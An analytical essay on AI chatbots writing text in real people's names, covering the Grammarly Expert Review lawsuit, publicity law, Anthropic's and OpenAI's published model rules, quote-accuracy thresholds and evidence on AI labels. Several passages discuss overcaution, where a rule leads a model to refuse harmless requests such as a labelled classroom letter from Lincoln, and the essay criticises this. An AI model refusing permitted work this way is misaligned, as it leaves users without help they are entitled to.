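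The experts included Stephen King and Kara Swisher. *The Future of Truth* misquoted Swisher two months later. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the feature also used lesser-known academics and people who had died, and that Grammarly had apparently not asked any of those listed. Casey Newton wrote in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* that he was surprised to learn of his own role, and Angwin learned of hers from his article.

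Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, first offered to let experts opt out. SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly shuts down ‘Expert Review’ after pushback from the real experts* (2026) reported that it had withdrawn the feature by 11 March. Angwin sued the same day in a federal court in New York, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the feature had used without consent. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John Koeltl as the judge. He does not appear to have ruled on her claims, and neither side has announced a settlement.

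An opt-out is a poor substitute for permission because it works only for people who know that a company is using their names. The dead experts, including Carl Sagan, could not have opted out.

Grammarly also had a disclaimer, quoted in Defector, that references to experts "do not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement by those individuals". A customer who read this would know that Angwin had not approved the advice, though a message about finding experts to review the piece gave a different impression. Even a perfectly clear disclaimer would only have informed customers that the experts had not agreed, and would not have been a substitute for the experts' consent.

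Much of the anger was about the quality of the advice. In LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026), Angwin complains that the edits in her name "were making the sentences worse, more complex". A customer who got a bad grade after following them might have blamed her. But even excellent advice would not have resolved her main grievance, which was that Grammarly was selling her judgment without asking her.

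Newton wondered how different this was from what every other AI company does. When a chatbot user asks for comments on an essay in the style of a well-known editor, the user picks the name and knows that the editor is not involved, whereas Grammarly picked the names and used them in a product it sold. The customers' interest under premise 3 is also unusually weak here, because they wanted better sentences and the same advice would have been just as useful without a name.

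### Whether publicity and replica laws reach text

Angwin relies on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. American states each have their own version, and lawmakers have been adding rules about digital replicas. Some of these rules protect names and can therefore apply to written text, while others cover only faces and voices.

| Rule | What it protects | Does it reach invented text? |
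|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50 | A living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice, in advertising or trade | Yes, if someone uses the name commercially |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | A person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness, on products or in advertising | Yes, on the same condition |
| NO FAKES bill, as introduced in Congress in April 2025 | A person's voice and visual likeness, against realistic computer-generated replicas | No |
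| Texas law on election deepfakes | Candidates, against deceptive videos shortly before a vote | No |
| UK Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 84 | People falsely named as the author of a work | Yes, once someone issues copies to the public |

The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a right to authorise digital replicas of themselves. It defines a replica as a highly realistic electronic representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness, in a recording, image or video. A forged letter from a senator falls outside this definition, however convincing it is, because it contains neither a voice nor a visual likeness. The bill could cover a recording of the letter read aloud in a cloned voice. It has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody, which advertisers like Paxton's campaign would probably invoke.

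State publicity laws cover names, but they apply only to commercial use, which excludes most of what chatbot users do. A teacher who asks for an invented speech by a politician is not using the politician's name commercially. It is less clear whether the developer is, since it charges for the chatbot. Angwin's case may not settle this, because Grammarly displayed the names itself. New York's courts also make broad exceptions for news and matters of public interest. Spahn won despite these exceptions because the biography of him was largely invented.

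British law deals with false authorship more directly. In 1997 London's *Evening Standard* ran a spoof diary of Alan Clark, a Conservative politician well known for his real diaries. Clark's name and photograph appeared at the top, and the introduction explained that the journalist Peter Bradshaw was imagining what Clark might write. Clark sued, and in 1998 a judge ruled for him because many readers would have taken the columns for his own work despite the introduction. The newspaper could keep parodying Clark as long as it made the real author clear. This comes close to the right rule for invented political speeches, since it protects politicians from false attribution without letting them forbid parody.

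The Texas election law did not help Talarico, who was running for federal office. According to Common Dreams, it covers only state races, and only in the last 30 days before the vote. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a bill to require disclosure of AI in political ads passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate.

### Public figures, private people and the dead

A senator's public role gives other people a reason to imagine the senator's speech on a bridge toll, but no comparable reason to imagine a love letter or a message to the senator's child. Even a public figure therefore has a strong claim to be asked before anyone writes some texts in their name. Labeling such a text as invented doesn't fully satisfy that claim, because writing it at all is intrusive.

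Consent matters more for private people than for public figures. The case for satirising the powerful does not justify inventing a neighbour's opinions, and few readers will have other statements by the neighbour to compare them with. The model also has no information about the neighbour except what the user chooses to reveal, so it has to make up a personality from that. If the user is in a dispute with the neighbour, the user's description is unlikely to be fair.

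Rehearsal is a sensible exception to the need for consent. Someone who dreads asking their boss for a raise might practise the conversation with a chatbot playing the boss. Asking the boss's permission would defeat the purpose, and the boss loses little if the exchange stays private. The exception no longer applies if the user wants an email from the boss agreeing to the raise, formatted so that it could pass for real.

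Danaher and Nyholm recommend getting a person's permission before that person dies. If nobody did, they suggest a period after the death during which others should not create a duplicate of the person. They mention 70 years as a rough guide because copyright commonly lasts that long after an author's death. By that guide, Lincoln's period would have run until 1935. It would have covered Whitney's version of the Lost Speech, which was published in 1896, when Lincoln's son could still object to it.

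Copyright is an odd guide to how long a dead person's wishes should count, since it also exists to provide an income for heirs and publishers. A better reason for a period of roughly this length is that people who knew the dead person may still be alive and may be hurt by what a model writes. They may also disagree with each other. A daughter might find comfort in a chatbot that talks like her father while her brother finds it unbearable, and neither can consent on his behalf. Some American laws, however, let heirs control the commercial use of a name, for 70 years after death in California and 40 in New York.

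Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, distinguish historical figures from people who are living or recently deceased. For someone like Kant, asking for consent makes little sense, and the remaining obligation is not to mislead readers. Danaher and Nyholm discuss a duplicate of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century defender of liberty, that argues for tyranny. They think a good person would avoid making one, but don't consider it seriously wrong. It could even be a good exercise if a teacher labelled it and asked a class to find where it departs from *On Liberty*.

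### Ghostwriting and the limits of permission

In November 1864 a Boston newspaper printed a letter of condolence from Lincoln to Lydia Bixby, a widow who was thought to have lost five sons in the Civil War. Historians have long disagreed about whether Lincoln or his secretary John Hay wrote it. The linguist Jack Grieve and colleagues compared its wording with the two men's other letters and concluded that Hay was almost certainly the author. If Hay wrote it with Lincoln's approval, the condolences were still Lincoln's, and Bixby was not deceived in any way that mattered to her. But a scholar who took the letter as a sample of Lincoln's prose would be misled.

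Permission to write for someone also has limits. An aide who answers a senator's routine mail has no authority to announce the senator's resignation. An AI assistant drafting for the aide can't see where that authority ends, but it can often tell when a letter makes a new promise or changes the senator's position, and can point this out before the aide sends it.

For most ghostwriting, having the named person review the text is a better safeguard than any permission given in advance. The tenant with the broken boiler reads the draft before sending it. If an AI agent wrote and sent the letter by itself, the tenant would have to decide beforehand what the agent may say to the landlord, and would be responsible for a letter they had never read.

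## What AI developers' published rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the instructions it sends to Claude at the start of every conversation. Most developers also have usage policies, which set rules for customers rather than for the model. These texts overlap on some requests to continue a person's words and don't cover others.

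### The rule on public figures in Claude's system prompt

The most direct rule on invented quotations is one sentence in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (1 September 2026). Under it, Claude will gladly write stories and other creative work about fictional characters but "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". Claude should also avoid persuasive writing that credits such people with made-up quotations. On its face, the rule covers a new "Dear friends," letter written in a senator's name, whoever asks for it.

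The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), dated 16 April, has the same rule in two sentences. The May 2025 prompt for the Claude 4 models also had it, but the second part covered public offices as well as public people. Without the word "offices", the rule no longer clearly covers an invented statement from a city's health department. Such a statement can do real damage, and Russian operators have claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority.

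The rule applies only on Claude's website and in its apps. Anthropic notes that its system prompt updates don't apply to the API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. A company that builds a speechwriting tool with the API writes its own prompt and can leave the rule out.

It is hard to judge how firm "avoids" is meant to be, because Anthropic uses it in the same prompt both for content that could help someone groom a child and for the word "honestly". The prompt has "never" for sexual content about children and "does not" for malicious code, so "avoids" might allow exceptions, but its use for grooming content makes that reading uncertain.

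The contrast with fictional characters suggests that the first half of the rule, on "content involving real, named public figures", is about creative writing, such as sketches and imagined speeches. Anthropic can't mean all content about public figures, such as a summary of a senator's voting record, because the prompt also lets Claude discuss virtually any topic factually. The second half would then cover other writing that contains a made-up remark, such as an opinion piece or a campaign leaflet. On this reading, Claude should avoid writing a comedy sketch about a senator, even a clearly labelled one, or a letter from Lincoln for a history class, since Anthropic makes no exception for satire or for the dead.

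Anthropic doesn't define "public figure". American courts have argued over the term for decades, and a town councillor or a person who once went viral might or might not count as one.

The rule doesn't cover private people, although they have a stronger claim than politicians to be asked before someone writes in their name. It doesn't directly forbid writing a confession in a neighbour's name, for example. Elsewhere in the September prompt, Claude is told to avoid speculating about anyone's motives, which might discourage it from making up a neighbour's thoughts, but that restriction doesn't apply if the user specifically asks for speculation.

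Under the April prompt, Claude can give people a politician's arguments without writing as the politician. If a user asks for persuasive writing in favour of a political position, Claude makes the best case that the position's defenders would make, presents it as theirs and adds opposing views at the end. For example, a teacher could get a speech against a bridge toll that isn't attributed to a senator.

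### A speech that Claude may neither recite nor continue

The September prompt also bars Claude from repeating the text of a song, poem, book or article "in whole or in part". This restriction does not appear in the April prompt's instructions on refusals. Anthropic makes an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Claude must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date, whatever the user says, and decline if it is unsure.

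For some famous texts, Claude therefore has reason to avoid both reciting the words from memory and making them up. Martin Luther King Jr. delivered "I Have a Dream" in Washington on 28 August 1963 and registered a copyright in it that year. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that he had not given up the copyright by delivering the speech to a large crowd and television cameras. The copyright should last until the end of 2058.

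Suppose a student types the opening of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, "I am happy to join with you today", and asks for the rest. Speeches are not on Anthropic's list, but this one appears in many books, so Claude may well treat it as a passage it cannot reproduce. It can't invent a continuation either, because King was a real, named public figure. It can still describe or analyse the speech, as it offers to do after declining to reproduce a work, or tell the student where to find an authorised text. This is fine for a student who wants to understand the speech, but less useful to one who wants to check a single sentence for an essay, because on a literal reading of "in part" Claude can't repeat even that sentence.

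If Claude reworded the speech just enough to avoid reproducing it but kept it in King's first person, that would be worse than declining, because the student would have a text that looked like King's but didn't match any record of what he said.

Many other speeches raise no copyright problem. The Gettysburg Address is in the public domain, and so is John F. Kennedy's 1961 inaugural address, as a work of the US government. The written exception covers neither speech, because it applies only to lyrics and poems. Its cutoff date is also earlier than necessary, since works published in 1929 and 1930 have now lost their US copyright. Claude would presumably still recite the Gettysburg Address, following the restriction's purpose more than its wording.

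### What Claude's constitution adds

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and colleagues, takes precedence over Anthropic's other guidance when the two conflict. It contains no rule on public figures. Its honesty norms protect the user, while Claude has to weigh possible harms to people outside the conversation.

To do that weighing, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would work best across all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the harm would be so great. It can fulfill other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage with the answer.

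Most people who request a senator's speech about a bridge toll are probably students, teachers or people having fun, and a forged speech on that subject would do limited harm, so writing it with a label seems right. But few honest users need a candidate's statement withdrawing from an election to be laid out as a press release and dated the day before the vote, and a single forger could use it to mislead thousands of voters before anyone corrected it.

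The constitution also says Claude should value creative work, and it treats brief quotation and parody as legitimate uses of existing texts. It counts needless refusals as failures, including refusals to engage with fiction, so Claude could hardly justify refusing the teacher who wants a letter from Lincoln. The system prompt, however, points towards refusing. If the constitution takes precedence, "avoids" must allow exceptions, but a user who reads only the prompt would not know this.

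### OpenAI's Model Spec in 2025

OpenAI starts by assuming that a request is allowed. Its Model Spec of 27 October 2025 gives every instruction a level of authority. Developers and users cannot override rules at the two highest levels, root and system. Most of the rest are defaults, and OpenAI prefers to place instructions at the lowest level, where context alone can override them. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing.

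OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has no rule against writing in a public figure's name. In an example from its February 2025 version, a user asks for a paragraph in which Lincoln urges modern Americans to treat each other with civility, and the correct response is to write it. OpenAI is stricter about audio. A system-level rule limits the assistant's speech to a preset voice, so it can't imitate a particular person's voice when reading such a paragraph aloud.

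OpenAI's rules say that, by default, the assistant should not mislead the user and should admit when it is unsure. A user can set this default aside by asking for fiction, but not by asking how a real speech continues. OpenAI's examples of execution errors also include inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which may then spread on social media. If a user asked for a senator's real words, an invented confession to bribery would be such an error.

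If a user reveals an illicit purpose, the assistant refuses, even if it would have helped someone else with the same request. If the purpose is unclear, it normally assumes good intentions. It "should never ask the user to clarify their intent" when deciding whether to refuse. This is sensible for attributed text, since a forger can lie about their plans. The assistant can still ask which of the senator's letters the user means, because the answer affects what it should write, not whether it should help.

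OpenAI concedes that a model can do little about abuses such as scams, which depend on how people use the text it writes. To counter them, OpenAI relies mainly on other measures, such as monitoring and blocking. For example, it banned the accounts behind the Russian campaign in Latin America.

OpenAI's rules also distinguish editing a text from continuing it, but only for restricted material. The assistant may translate, summarise or correct such material when a user pastes it in, but may not supply missing parts. The same distinction would be useful for letters and speeches, because correcting a senator's grammar leaves the statement largely intact and writing its ending does not.

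The Spec has only one detailed example of quotation, in which a user asks for a sample of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer clearly marks the line as a quotation and criticises it, while the rejected answer gives it without criticism. The example is less helpful than it first seems because the approved answer credits the line to an unnamed leaflet from the 1930s, which nobody could look up. OpenAI was evidently thinking about the quotation's context rather than its source.

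### What OpenAI changed in 2026

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to the Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes are relevant when someone asks for the end of Lincoln's Lost Speech, because the request assumes that a text survives.

On 29 October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes attention to the people affected and respect for social and professional norms. A senator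 whose name appears on an invented letter is clearly affected, and journalists and scholars share a norm against making up quotations. GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model in the Spec, could infer from these values that it should label the letter as invented.

The change to OpenAI's Model Spec is smaller than the new headings suggest. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the chain of command fundamentally intact. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. But OpenAI now puts more emphasis on private information and applicable law when it explains what root rules are for. This could help a neighbour whose personal details a user wants to include in a fake message.

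Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. Attributed text could supply some harder examples, such as a press aide who asks for a statement in a senator's name but can't prove that the senator agreed. That request would test several of the five values at once.

A new passage in OpenAI's rules about a user who might later regret sending an angry email is relevant to the tenant's letter about the boiler. GPT can point out the possible regret, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. It could therefore suggest a calmer ending for the letter to the landlord and let the tenant choose.

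### A style rule that OpenAI did not announce

In July 2026, ChatGPT also began declining requests to imitate famous writers, Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*. Users could not have predicted this change from the 2025 Spec. When Ars Technica asked for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King, ChatGPT said it could not write in his "exact style" and offered an original piece built on "small-town dread". Keverenge says OpenAI made the change quietly while fighting several copyright lawsuits.

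Reports differ on its scope. Keverenge's article describes it as protecting living authors, while Moon's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (2026) includes dead ones. It is also unclear whether a politician who has written a memoir counts as an author. OpenAI committed in the 2025 Spec to being open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, and it could have answered these questions by publishing a sentence or two.

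The new behaviour goes further than copyright law requires but does little to prevent false attribution. A story written in King's style but under the user's own name isn't falsely attributed to him. A forged letter from a senator can fool people even if it is written in plain official prose.

### Rules for the customer

Usage policies address forgery more directly, because they can cover what a customer does with a text. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 forbid impersonation, fraud, scams, spam and political campaigning. A campaign worker who uses ChatGPT to rehearse answers to an opponent may therefore break OpenAI's terms, even though the Spec doesn't require the assistant to refuse.

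Google's December 2024 policy for generative AI prohibits impersonating anyone, living or dead, without explicit disclosure in order to deceive. Google allows for exceptions on educational, artistic and other grounds. The policy fits the distinction between imitation and forgery, since it permits a letter in Lincoln's voice that is labelled as an imitation but prohibits offering the same letter to a collector as a discovery.

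Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for its Llama 3 models instead bases its rule on permission. It lists impersonating another person without consent, authorisation or a legal right as one example of deception. Under this wording, the forger breaks the rule but the senator's aide doesn't. However, Meta releases these models for people to run on their own computers, so it usually can't see when somebody breaks the rule.

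### The running examples under each set of rules

The table applies the rules to four requests: continuing the Gettysburg Address, completing Lincoln's Lost Speech, writing a new letter from a living senator, and finishing the tenant's letter.

| Request | Claude's system prompt (September 2026) | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Google's and Meta's usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
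| Gettysburg Address | No clear answer, since the exception for old works covers only lyrics and poems | Recite it and admit any doubt about the wording | Recite it and admit any doubt about the wording | Allowed |
| Lost Speech | Avoid composing a new version; no answer on whether to warn about Whitney's | Explain that no reliable text survives; a new version is fine if the user knows it is new | Much the same as the constitution | Allowed unless the user passes off a new version as Lincoln's |
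| Senator's letter | Avoid writing it, even for the senator's aide | Weigh the likely uses, and don't present it to the user as real | Write it unless the user reveals an illicit purpose | Google forbids using it to deceive; Meta forbids impersonation without permission |
| Tenant's letter | No answer, as the tenant is a private person | Help, without inventing facts | Help, without inventing facts | Allowed |

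The developers' rules differ most on the senator's letter. A model following Anthropic's prompt would refuse the aide and the satirist as well as the forger, while one following OpenAI's Spec would help all three unless the forger revealed the plan. None of the rules clearly requires a model to check whether the senator has already published the letter the user wants.

### Fixed rules or judgement

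The best reason for a fixed rule is that a model can't distinguish the aide from the forger. If it decides case by case, its answer depends on the story each user tells, and a determined forger can keep changing the story until one works. Changing the story doesn't help if the model never writes in a living politician's name. Journalists and politicians can also check from outside whether a model follows such a rule. Askell and colleagues, who generally favour judgement, accept that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate.

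The case for judgement is that a short rule can be a poor fit for the harm it is meant to prevent. Under the wording of Claude's system prompt, Claude should avoid writing a classroom letter from Lincoln, but the prompt doesn't mention a fake confession attributed to a neighbour. Anthropic could add an exception for the dead and a clause for private people, but it would then need to decide how to treat a senator who died last week and a neighbour who is standing for mayor.

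OpenAI's written defaults are a middle course. In March 2026, OpenAI argued against training models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be making very broad moral judgments. It had also explained in the 2025 Spec that it isn't practical for a model to work everything out from general principles during a conversation, and that trying makes its behaviour less predictable. A default gives the model a starting point, which users can change by saying what they want. This works for the comedy writer but offers little protection to the senator, who is not in the conversation and so can't change the default.

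A fixed rule works best when the model can tell whether it is about to break it. A model can't know what a user will do with an invented speech, so it should mostly use judgement about whether to write one, with firm refusals for a few dangerous cases such as the fake withdrawal before an election. A fixed rule is better suited to how the model presents the words. Even when it is unsure whether it is remembering a line or making it up, it can tell whether it has a source in front of it and whether it has warned the user that the line may be invented. A rule against presenting words as a person's exact words without a source or a warning would protect the student without stopping the teacher or the satirist. The rule in Anthropic's prompt is instead about composing the words, so the student's case is covered by the constitution.

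## Declining, hedging, labelling and looking up the source

Suppose a student gives a chatbot the first line of a senator's speech and asks for the rest. The chatbot can supply the words without comment, decline, hedge, label the words as invented or look for the source. The student will draw a different conclusion about where the words came from in each case, so a poor choice can mislead the student even when the words are harmless.

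### How sure a model should be

If the chatbot supplies the words without comment, the student will take them for the senator's own. That is the most useful response if they are and the worst if they aren't, so it depends on how likely the words are to be authentic. Let *p* be that probability, *b* the benefit of a correct quotation and *c* the cost of a false one, and count saying nothing as zero. On average, presenting the words as authentic is worth

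$$p\,b-(1-p)\,c$$

This is better than saying nothing only if

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a false quotation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good (*b* = 1, *c* = 9), *p* must exceed 0.9. At exactly 0.9, the model would give nine correct quotations for every false one, and the good and the harm would cancel out.

The harm, *c*, depends on what the words say and where they will be used. For a harmless quip in a pub quiz, *c* might be no larger than *b*, and the threshold falls to 0.5. For a confession to bribery, *c* might be 99 times *b*, and the threshold rises to 0.99. A developer has to choose these numbers, and people will disagree about them. The calculation also weighs a benefit to the student against harm that falls largely on the senator. Someone who thinks the senator shouldn't be harmed for the student's convenience can make *c* larger, but no finite value represents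 the view that the trade is never acceptable.

The model also has to estimate the probability, and its internal signs of uncertainty are only a rough guide. For a popular misquotation such as the Voltaire line, *p* is close to zero even when the model is sure of the wording.

Saying nothing isn't the only alternative. Suppose that hedging reduces the benefit of a correct quotation from 1 to 0.8, because the student now has to check it, and the cost of a false one from 9 to 3. Suppose also that looking up the source always settles the question and costs 0.1 in delay. The average values are then:

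| Probability that the words are authentic | Present without comment | Hedge | Look up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.0 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

With these numbers, looking up the source is the best choice when *p* is between 0.1 and about 0.99. A model without a search tool does best to hedge when *p* is between about 0.79 and 0.97, and should present the words without comment only above 0.97. This threshold is higher than 0.9 because hedging is a better alternative than silence.

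The threshold applies to recalled text, not to text that is openly invented. The variable *c* measures the harm of wrongly believing that the senator said the words, and a comedy writer who asks for a new speech doesn't believe that. Applying the formula anyway would rule out every sketch and mock debate, because *p* is zero by design when the speech is new. For invented text, the model should consider whether the speech is likely to hurt someone if it spreads, and whether the person named has a strong claim to be asked first.

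### Declining

Declining is the safest response for the person named because it is the only one that leaves nothing to copy. But a bare refusal leaves the user unsure whether the speech doesn't exist, the model doesn't remember it, it is under copyright or the developer has a rule about politicians. A short reason removes most of this doubt.

A careless refusal can create a false belief. If a user asks for the rest of a senator's confession to bribery and the chatbot replies that it can't reproduce the confession, the user may well conclude that there was one. The chatbot should say instead that it knows of no such confession.

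When the person really said the words, a model that declines to supply them fails the user, such as a voter who wants the exact wording of a senator's recorded insult. This kind of over-refusal is easy to test for.

Refusing also does less to stop forgers than it once did. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news passages and could not tell machine-written passages from human ones. They rated passages from freely downloadable models with as few as 7 billion parameters no differently from GPT-4o's. A forger can run a model of that size at home, where no developer's refusal applies. Refusing to write a fake withdrawal statement just before an election still has some value, since it may delay a forger who is short of time.

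### Hedging

A hedge suits a passage that the model partly remembers, not one it has just composed. The user gets a passage to work with and a reason to check it. A hedge is useful only if it varies with the evidence that the wording is accurate. If a chatbot adds "this may not be exact" to every quotation, including the Gettysburg Address, users learn nothing from the warning and soon stop reading it.

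The hedge "may not be exact" also covers too much, from a misplaced comma to an invented paragraph. A better hedge identifies the doubtful part. The model might say that it is confident of the first sentence of a speech but not of the two after it, so the student knows where to start checking.

### Imitations that readers believe

Labels would matter less if readers could recognise an imitation unaided. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), with 948 people chosen to represent British society. They took questions and answers from 30 episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, broadcast between 2020 and 2022, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions while impersonating the panellists. Half the panellists were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and doctors.

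Participants rated how likely each answer was to have come from the named person. Those who saw one answer at a time rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, by 0.66 standard deviations. The gap shrank to 0.22 when both answers appeared side by side. Participants gave real answers lower ratings when the researchers credited them to a randomly chosen public figure, so they weren't simply accepting whatever they read.

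The imitations often misrepresented what the panellists had said. Participants judged about half of the pairs to differ in content and only about a third to be similar. How closely an imitation matched the real answer made almost no difference to how authentic it seemed.

The comparison favoured ChatGPT because the panellists were speaking live under pressure, while the model produced finished prose. The panellists said "I think" far more often than their imitations did, for example. A senator's real letter has usually been through several drafts, so an imitation would probably have less of an advantage. But the model was also much weaker than today's. The study appeared in *PLOS ONE* in July 2026 as *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, with the same main result.

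Software can pick up differences that readers miss. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) had three older models imitate poets and politicians and measured perplexity, which is how hard the words are for a language model to predict. In one comparison the human originals scored about 64 and the imitations between 18 and 28. Herbold and colleagues report that a classifier sorted real answers from imitations with 89 per cent accuracy. That accuracy is too low for screening what people post. If one statement in a hundred were fake, and the classifier erred equally often on real and fake ones, only about one in thirteen flagged statements would be fake.

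Over 85 per cent of the British participants wanted any use of AI in public debate to be made explicit.

### Where to put a label

The obvious place for a label is a note before the text, such as "Invented for a class debate; the senator did not say this". The note takes a few seconds to read and leaves the speech intact, but it is easily lost. Someone who copies only the second paragraph omits it without meaning to, and Whitney's Lost Speech now circulates without its original reservations too.

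A label inside the text is more likely to survive copying than one outside it. The model can put the word "imagined" in the title, greeting and signature, or make the fiction clear in the speech itself, for instance by having Lincoln remark on how strange it is to address people born two centuries after him. A long enough excerpt will include one of these labels, but a single sentence may not. A forger can also delete them all in a minute, and an actor who has to read the speech aloud will find them a nuisance.

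The model can also describe the senator's likely view in the third person, which leaves nothing in the senator's voice to copy. "The senator would probably oppose the toll, because commuters would pay most of it" is the writer's prediction, and any part of it that makes sense alone still reads as a prediction. The choice of verb matters, because "The senator said that commuters would pay most of it" is a claim that the senator made the point, even without quotation marks.

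Reported speech is useful for real statements too. A model might be 70 per cent sure of a senator's exact words about a toll and 97 per cent sure of the senator's position. It can then report the position without quoting the senator.

Of these labels, reported speech survives copying best, but it doesn't survive a careless summary. The tool that misled The New York Times turned Pierre Poilievre's general views into a quotation. Reported speech is also no use to a comedy writer, who needs lines for an actor to say. A model can use reported speech when people want to know what the senator thinks, and write in the first person when they need the senator's voice, with a note at the top and at least one mark within the text.

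### What readers do with labels

In surveys, nearly everyone notices an AI label and believes it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the European Union's label for AI-generated content on a chatbot, and 97.8 per cent of participants could recall the label afterwards.

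People who aren't paying close attention may do much worse. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI-generated image, with or without a credit or label. Participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from, many thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and the labels did little to correct them.

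People who believed the label often found the text just as convincing. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label did not significantly change that. It didn't affect judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the message either. The chatbot shifted opinion by 13.1 points with the EU label and 12.6 without it. More specific warnings have had mixed results. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, warnings that a chatbot tended to flatter its users lowered their trust in it but hardly changed how far they followed its advice.

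These results are weaker evidence against labelling invented quotations than they seem. An argument for paying student athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it, so readers have no strong reason to discount it. But the force of a quotation attributed to a senator depends on the senator having said it, and a good label denies that. The closest evidence comes from images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users posts with real and AI-generated pictures, mostly of political events, and asked whether each event had happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations. A label reading "Misleading" had almost the same effect. Labels can therefore change what people think happened, though after a drop of that size many people would still believe the post.

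The wording of a label affects how much readers distrust a text. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers assume that a headline labelled this way is entirely the work of AI, and they are less sceptical if told that the AI only helped. Lin and Zhang found in an experiment with 433 people that disclosing the use of AI made even correct science texts less credible.

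A chatbot's label should therefore show whether the words are authentic, not whether a machine typed them. A student who saw "AI-generated" above a correct recital of the Gettysburg Address might doubt words that Lincoln really wrote. An AI label also wouldn't show that the Voltaire line is misattributed, because a person, Hall, wrote it.

Labelling some items can make the rest seem truer. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, found that partial labelling made unlabelled content look more authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that this effect was about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect on labelled content. If the same ratio held for invented quotations, a chatbot that labelled fewer than about one in six of them would add more false belief than it removed. That estimate may be too pessimistic,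 because the effect in their German study was clear only for real photographs, where extra belief is welcome. For unlabelled AI images, it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Both studies also tested images rather than quotations. Still, a chatbot that labels its inventions only occasionally gives users a reason to trust the ones it leaves unlabelled.

Even a reader who accepts that words are invented may think less of the person named. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fabricated videos of politicians but did not undo the bad feeling the videos had caused. Most of that feeling faded within a week. Text may have a weaker effect than video, but labelling it as invented does not justify writing something degrading about a real person.

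### What Article 50 requires

The European Union's AI Act, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this duty or its date.

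The amendment gave some developers more time to meet a separate duty in Article 50, which is to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. Developers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

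Little of this applies to the student. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission's guidelines exempt both fiction and chatbot replies that only the user sees from the labelling duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Act also excludes personal, non-professional use. A private person who posted an unreviewed AI letter in a senator's name as a prank would not have to label it, but a campaign that published the same letter would.

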